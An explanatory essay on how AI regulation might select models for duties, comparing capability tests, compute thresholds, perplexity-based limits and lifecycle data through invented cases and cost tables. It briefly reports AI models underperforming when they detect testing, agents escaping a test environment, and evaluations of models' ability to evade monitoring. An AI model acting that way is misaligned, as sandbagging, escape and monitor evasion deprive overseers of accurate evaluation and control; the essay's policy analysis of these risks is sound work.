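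A high score on general benchmarks does not by itself make a model dangerous. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, adds that a model below the frontier may still help with a cyberattack, and that general benchmarks often do not measure this ability. Vanschoren recommends a second set of tests for particular harms, and would require the expensive ones only for models that exceed a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses.

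Tests for specific harms can come much closer to measuring what regulators care about. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum describes a test for biological weapons in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. If 10% succeed alone and 30% succeed with the model, a trial needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so it is far too expensive to run on every new model.

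Cheaper safety tests exist, but their quality varies. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 of them. Many cover a very narrow subject or use model-written questions, which can be unreliable.

### Late results, small budgets and deliberate failure

Nobody can test a model before it exists, but forecasts can give some warning. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* describes a method that predicts a future model's rating in public head-to-head comparisons from its release date, and then its benchmark scores from that rating. The forecasters had to make separate predictions for agents with basic tools and for agents with better tools and more inference compute, so even the forecast depends on how hard someone tries to get a good result.

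Whether a test after training comes too late depends on the duty. It is early enough for deciding whether to release a model, but too late for requiring a secure test environment, because agents can escape during the test itself, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

The result of a capability test also depends on the inference budget, as the AI Security Institute's hacking tests showed. A capability threshold therefore has to specify a budget, or a developer could determine whether a model passes by choosing the budget.

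A developer can also lower a score by giving the model poor tools or vague instructions, and the model may underperform if it detects that it is being tested. One defence is to keep some test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, as in AILuminate, a set of safety tests that Vanschoren describes. An evaluator can also briefly train the model to perform as well as it can on the test, which tends to reveal abilities that the developer or the model has hidden. But this requires access to the model's weights, which developers rarely give outsiders.

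### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that falls between compute and capability tests. During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text and assigns a probability to each possible token. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss:

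log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

where T is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. With natural logarithms, that means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. A model at 0.69 would give it 50%.

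Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods in AI only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is what should be tracked. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and expects models to notice more often that they are being tested. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible condition for crossing them is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

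This proposal concerns duties, since it would determine when developers must stop. Perplexity could also be used to decide which models a law covers. It has a clear advantage over training compute for that purpose, because it reflects improvements in training efficiency and compute does not. It can also be measured as soon as pre-training ends, before the model can do much harm.

Judging by OpenAI's data, such a warning would have been useful in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. Toby Ord worries that the apparent acceleration comes from the way OpenAI measured log-perplexity, and OpenAI admits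 that its sample of text is small.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, loss does not reflect anything that a model learns through reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives o3's score as 149, also with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between those two models' losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more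 capable o3.

OpenAI's own curve supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the curve barely moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. The curve therefore doesn't show the arrival of reasoning models.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could raise its model's loss with almost no harm to the model. For example, the developer could train the model to reduce the probability of every sensible prediction by a tenth and spread the freed probability over nonsense. This raises log-perplexity by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which would move a model from 0.65 to about 0.755, back to the permitted side of a limit at 0.70. The most likely next token would nearly always stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a cruder example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing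 proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to catch obvious tricks like this, but think it may be unclear whether some changes, such as a new training objective, count as gaming.

The third objection is that a limit that applies only to pre-training will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic says it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

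Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but the first splits it into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,600. Their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.63, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive limit would favour OpenAI. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead is an easy fix.

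Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and acknowledged that perplexity does not capture advances outside pre-training. Kaplan would also track loss, along with a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think even the simple version of Pachocki's limits would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though Pachocki does not name one. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise companies would accumulate unused methods, and progress could jump when the limit ended or someone stole those methods.

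Perplexity could supplement training compute as a trigger for regulatory coverage because a low figure is good evidence that a model is strong, though a high figure does little to show that a model is harmless.

### Five test cases

The following invented models show where each measure fails:

- **Internal model.** A laboratory spends 5 × 10^26 FLOP on training it. Only the laboratory's staff and agents use it, and the laboratory has nothing on sale.
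- **Small reasoning model.** A small company trains it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A criminal group gives it a billion tokens for one hacking job.
- **Popular chatbot.** A large, profitable company trains it with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It answers without long reasoning and has a billion users.
- **Open-weight model.** Its developer trains it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, teaches it to reason at length and gives it away. Strangers run it.
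- **Distilled agent.** A startup trains a small reasoning model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, using the outputs of a much larger one, and sells it as an agent to 500 firms.

All the systems except the chatbot are assumed to have some dangerous ability. The thresholds are 10^26 FLOP for training compute, Ord's two tiers for compute including inference, 10 million monthly users for reach, and $500 million each for annual revenue and lifetime cost. The capability test covers hacking and biology.

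| Case | Training compute | Compute including inference | Reach | Revenue | Lifetime cost | Capability test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal model | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, late | Yes |
| Small reasoning model | No | Yes | No | No | No | Only with a large budget |
| Popular chatbot | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, late | No |
| Open-weight model | Only in Europe | Yes | Hosted copies only | No | No | Yes |
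| Distilled agent | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The measures also differ in when the answer is available, who can check it, and how many harmless models they cover:

| Measure | Earliest answer | Who could check | Harmless models also covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training | Cloud companies, or a regulator comparing two estimates | Some very large ones |
| Compute including inference | Before training for the upper tier, after it for the lower | The same, plus someone who tests for long reasoning | Most reasoning models above 10^24 FLOP |
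| Reach | After release | Regulators, from providers' user records | Popular ones |
| Revenue | After the financial year | Accountants | Anything a large company makes |
| Lifetime cost | Months or years after release | Auditors, if they can divide shared costs | Popular or inefficient ones |
| Capability test | After training, before release | Evaluators with access, or anyone if the weights are open | Few, if the test resembles a real attack |

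**The internal model** is the strongest case for a training-compute threshold, which would cover the model before it exists. At $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, training costs about $350 million, so a lifetime-cost threshold would apply only after the laboratory had spent another $150 million running the model. A capability test works if the law requires it before staff begin to rely on the model.

That success depends on the assumption of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a disclosure from December 2026 casts doubt on that assumption. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He said that some took considerably less, and that the models below this level include ones that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says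 the figure includes reinforcement learning, and another commenter guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP. If the laboratory in this example were as efficient, it might need only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its model would fall below the American threshold.

McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. This claim is harder to check, because the agents were OpenAI's and Anthropic says it doesn't know other developers' training figures. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June.

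**The small reasoning model** escapes every measure based on size or money. At the AI Security Institute's prices, a billion tokens cost about $200. Ord's lower tier covers the model but not the criminal's use of it, so it can only make the developer test with a large budget before release. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) gives early evidence that small models deserve attention. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. Llama also took less compute to train, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP compared with about 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, by the six-operations rule. Cohere develops models and has an interest in how laws treat smaller ones, though the comparison is easy to check.

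For **the popular chatbot**, the harm comes from ordinary mistakes or a slight bias spread across a billion people. Reach detects this directly, while revenue detects it only because the owner happens to be rich. A test for dangerous abilities correctly finds none. The regulator needs the other kind of test Vanschoren describes, which measures what a model tends to do, such as how often it gives biased answers.

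Open-weight models are the easiest to test and the hardest to control after release. Anyone can repeat the developer's tests, so others would probably discover any false results. But people can also remove the safeguards through further training, so the tests before release have to include versions deliberately retrained for harm. Measures based on user numbers or costs would miss every privately run copy.

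**The distilled agent** gets its ability from compute that another company used. Suppose the startup used 5 trillion tokens from a large model with 100 billion active parameters. Producing those tokens took 10^24 FLOP, so even a full count of the agent's compute comes to only 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A capability test works here, but the startup will often change the agent's tools and instructions, and each change can make the test result out of date.

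### Cheap filter first, evidence second

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer most of these failures. In the two-stage system that Transformer proposed in 2024, a compute threshold only selects models for testing, and the restrictions depend on the test results. The system was meant for abilities that models do not have yet and that should appear first in the largest ones. Transformer accepts that other harms, such as bias, need other rules, so the chatbot does not count against the system.

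When a compute threshold decides which models get tested, it can make two kinds of mistake, and testing can correct only one. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the tests clear it and the developer loses some money. But nobody tests a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, so that mistake goes uncorrected. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP sends only the internal model to testing. Lowering it to 10^25 adds the open-weight model, but the small reasoning model and the distilled agent are still not tested.

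A lower filter sends more models to testing, and the added cost depends on the price of each test. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them dangerous (both counts are invented), and a full evaluation costs $2 million. An automated screen costs $10,000, roughly the price of ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks.

| Design | Full evaluations | Dangerous models found | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
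| Evaluate everything fully | 1,000 | 10 | $2 billion |
| Filter at 10^26 FLOP | 30 | 5 | $60 million |
| Filter at 10^24 FLOP | 200 | 9 | $400 million |
| Filter at 10^24 FLOP, then an automated screen | 40 | 8 | $82 million |

The difference between the first two designs supports Transformer's case for a filter. But the last design finds more dangerous models than the second for little more money, and a startup can afford $10,000. Cheap automated tests have therefore weakened the case for a high compute threshold, though not the case for some filter.

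An automated screen is the easiest kind of test to fail on purpose, and it works far better for hacking than for biology, where the best evidence comes from trials with people. A lower compute threshold may still be worth having for biology. President Biden's executive order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

A law can also cover more models by applying the threshold to companies. If one model above 10^26 FLOP brings its developer under the law, the regulator can also ask about that developer's more efficient models. This would probably close the gap that McCandlish described, provided Anthropic has at least one model above the threshold. It would not cover the startup with the distilled agent. For that, the regulator needs a power like the European Commission's to designate a model based on evidence of its capabilities.

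### What lifecycle information adds to a test

A test result describes a model on one day, with one set of tools and one budget, but the second stage has to set duties for conditions that keep changing. Vanschoren argues that fixed benchmarks cannot anticipate every harmful interaction and that monitoring must continue after release. The regulator can supplement the test with information from the rest of the model's life. It can use declared budgets and tools to check whether the test still matches the product, monthly use to estimate how many people a shared flaw would reach, and incident reports to identify failures the test missed.

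The most useful information about the internal model concerns research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly measuring how much AI research a company's AI systems do, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Lorica would give the first two at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

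The division of compute among uses is the only one of these measures that resembles a cost, and it is informative because it shows how the total is spent. If a laboratory moved half its chips from serving customers to research run by AI agents, its total bill would stay the same but its risk would be very different. A regulator who knew only the lifetime cost would not see the change.

Nobody can supply this information for private copies of the open-weight model, so the regulator has to rely mainly on tests done before release.
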